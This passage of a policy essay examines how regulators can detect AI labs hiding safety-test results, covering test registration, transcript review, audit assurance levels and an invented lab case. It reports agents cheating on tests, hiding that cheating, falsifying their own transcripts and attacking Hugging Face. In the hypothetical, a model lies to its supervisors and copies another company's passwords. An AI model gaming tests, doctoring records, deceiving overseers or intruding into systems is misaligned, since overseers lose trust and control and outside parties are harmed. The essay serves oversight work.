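*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI tests, includes an item on whether the test's developers published a timestamped plan before building it. The plan should include criteria for excluding tasks, so that nobody can later drop the tasks a model failed by calling them faulty.

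The biggest weakness of registration is that AI tests are quick and private. A drug trial can take years and involve dozens of hospitals, so it is hard to hide. A lab can run a test in an afternoon and register it the next day if the result is good. Regulators therefore have to compare the register with automatic logs of everything the lab ran.

Even an imperfect register makes it harder for a lab to excuse undisclosed results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes registering research plans with an authority, notes that bypassing the register would itself be a flagrant violation. The same would be true of a register of safety tests, so an investigator who found an unregistered test would not have to prove that the lab meant to hide the result.

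*Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that registration can lengthen projects and make researchers more stressed, although they generally recommend it. Publishing a detailed plan could also reveal trade secrets or let someone train a model to pass the planned tests. A lab could avoid this by giving the plan to the regulator and publishing only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.

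Labs also run many small tests to find bugs, and registering all of them would waste time. But if labs could exempt anything they called debugging, they would be tempted to give that label to tests that went badly. A better rule would cover every test above a certain size and any test the lab relies on when deciding whether to release a model.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model was asked, what it did and often its written reasoning. Regulators can correct a lab's summary by reading the transcripts, as the FDA reviewer did for Avandia with patients' case files.

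In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. The transcripts showed that the agents could already produce the answers to a test and were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. A summary of their actions would not have shown this. News reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

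The investigation also shows how hard it is to get complete transcripts. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they asked how the company had compiled the data, and then what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a more comprehensive set on the third visit. The first set was incomplete even though OpenAI appears to have been cooperative.

The transcripts were too long for even METR's experts to read in full, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few government agencies could repeat this for every incident.

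The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Investigators normally worry that a company will alter its records, but here its product did, apparently without the company's knowledge. A useful rule would therefore require labs to store logs where neither the model nor the staff running the test can edit them.

Full transcripts raise confidentiality problems. Transcripts from public products contain users' private conversations, transcripts from security tests may show how to break into other companies, and a model's raw reasoning could help rivals copy the model. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 direct excerpts of reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest.

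These are mostly reasons to control what investigators publish or take away, not what they read. Anthropic gives some outside reviewers the redacted parts of a risk report and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. A regulator could review transcripts in a similar way, after removing users' names.

### How the methods compare

Tips and compelled documents need the least adaptation, because labs have employees, emails and lawyers like any other company. But a tip can only come from a person who knows what happened. About 1,200 AI agents used the message board that METR studied, and OpenAI's staff did not know at the time that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face. As models do more of a lab's work, employees may see less of what a regulator needs to know.

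The table applies the four questions to each method. A dash means that the method doesn't depend on that question.

| Method | Record outside the firm? | Can outsiders test the product? | Complete list? | Can the regulator understand it? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking incidents that reach other organisations | Often, but it may not name the lab | – | No | Yes | Usable with changes |
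| Cross-checking internal training and testing | Rarely, apart from cloud providers' records | – | No | Partly | Weak |
| Testing released models | – | Yes | – | Yes, unless the model recognises the test | Ready to use |
| Testing internal models | – | Only with access from the lab | No | With expert help | Usable with changes |
| Registering tests in advance | Yes, once the lab files its plan | – | Yes, if logs confirm it | Yes | Usable with changes |
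| Reading logs and transcripts | No | – | Only if logging is automatic | With expert and AI help | Usable with changes |
| Tips and compelled documents | Sometimes, in a witness's memory or files | – | No | Yes | Ready to use |

A method is "ready to use" if a regulator could start using it without new technology or a new reporting system, whether or not it catches most omissions.

### Four levels of audit

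An auditor can combine several of these methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify labs' claims about safety and security. Some of the contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

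| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of queries to versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results and broken internal rules | Problems outside the sample and hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
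| AAL-3, high | Years of access to any model, process or decision | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

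At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's word for most things. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether the company picked its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small expenses for a company with billions in revenue.

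The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that serious investment begins soon. The first two assessments inside labs were much shorter than AAL-2 requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026. That summer, the investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack took six days.

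Brundage and colleagues concede that completeness is the central difficulty at the higher levels. An auditor can check every document it receives and still not know what is missing. Small actions, such as turning off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, can also have large effects.

The proposal's main technical method is compute accounting, which tracks what a lab's chips were doing. If the lab can account for 95% of its computing power, any secret training run has to fit within the other 5%. But an undisclosed safety test may use too little computing power for this method to detect. To find such tests, the proposal relies on random samples of logs and rewards for whistleblowers. It also recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

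The details that would convince outsiders are often the ones a lab most needs to protect. Cryptography could eventually let a lab prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but researchers have tried confidential testing of this general kind only on small systems. An audit can also go out of date within days if the lab changes the model, so the higher audit levels require continuous monitoring.

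### Objections to deeper oversight

One serious objection is that labs would capture their auditors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access if it writes a harsh report.

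This worry is realistic. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its OpenAI investigation that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgements during drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would have felt less of it.

Requiring auditors to wait between jobs and publicly disclose their financial interests would help. The Gujarat experiment suggests going further and having someone other than the lab choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues require payment from outside the lab at AAL-3 and want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, using standards approved by the government. Government testers are not automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing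 centre have been reporting informally to a White House office.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Assigning auditors at random works badly if only a few organisations can do the job and most of them hope to work for the lab.

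Training more auditors will take years, but regulators don't need experts for every check. A junior official can notice that a lab registered 40 tests and reported 34. Agencies should start with checks like this and save their few experts for questions such as whether a model detected that it was being tested.

Labs object that auditors could leak valuable or dangerous methods. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish for this reason. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working inside a lab will see more secrets, sometimes by accident. But they point out that the lab can protect sensitive systems better on its own premises than over a remote connection, because it can supervise evaluators and limit what they take out of the building.

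Charnock and colleagues would give the lab only a narrow right to redact sensitive information before publication. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. This seems a fair compromise, although readers would still have to trust the evaluator about what was missing.

Finally, closer oversight could lead labs to run fewer tests. If every bad result brings an investigation, a lab may decide not to look for problems, as Sattizahn alleged Meta did. Registration can't prevent this, because it lists only the tests a lab plans to run. Regulators would need to require a minimum set of tests. This is one reason to take seriously the mandatory experiments that Ezell and Bucknall list as a remedy. Regulators could also be more lenient with labs that report bad results promptly.

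### An invented case: 40 tests and one vague sentence

Suppose Northlake, an imaginary lab, registers 40 safety tests of a new model, runs them all, and sends the regulator the results of only 34. In its report, the lab also writes that a model "briefly accessed an external system during testing, with no effect on customers".

The regulator doesn't know what really happened. Three of the six missing tests failed because of software errors, and in the other three the model lied to the people supervising it. In the incident, an internal version of the model spent nine hours in another company's file storage and copied two passwords.

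The regulator should begin by ordering Northlake to preserve its logs, transcripts and staff messages. This takes almost no effort, and it has to come before any question that would reveal what the regulator suspects.

Next, an official compares the report with the register, which takes minutes and identifies the six missing tests by name. Without the register, the 34 results would have looked complete. Northlake has to explain each omission in a signed answer. It blames "technical problems" for all six, but only three had them.

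The regulator then asks Northlake which company's system the model entered and gets that company's access log before asking Northlake for a detailed account. The log shows nine hours of activity, so "briefly" was misleading. It also shows that someone copied the passwords. But it can't show why the model did this, or whether Northlake's staff ignored a warning.

Transcripts can answer more of these questions, but they take much longer to read. The regulator should demand those from the incident and all six missing tests, which reveal the three cases of lying. It should also read a random sample from the 34 reported tests, in case Northlake described some of them misleadingly. If three of the 34 descriptions are misleading, the chance that a sample of eight includes at least one of them is

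1 − (26 × 25 × 24) ÷ (34 × 33 × 32) ≈ 57%.

Reading 17 transcripts would raise the chance to 89%.

The regulator now knows enough to test the model. It chooses the internal version and repeats the three tests in which the model lied. The model lies again in two of them but not in the third. Northlake may have fixed the problem, the first result may have been a fluke, or the model may have recognised the test.

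Interviews under oath should come last, when investigators have documents to ask about. If they had started with interviews, an employee could have repeated that there were technical problems. Now they can ask who read the transcripts and who decided to leave out the three results. (If an employee had contacted the regulator at the start, investigators should have spoken to her straight away, since she might have told them which files to preserve.)

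Even after all this, some things could remain hidden. A researcher may have run a 41st test without registering it. The cloud provider's records might show the extra computing, but not if the test was small. A manager may have cancelled another test in a conversation that nobody wrote down. The model may also have entered a second company's system without anyone knowing, if that company kept no logs and Northlake's monitoring missed it.
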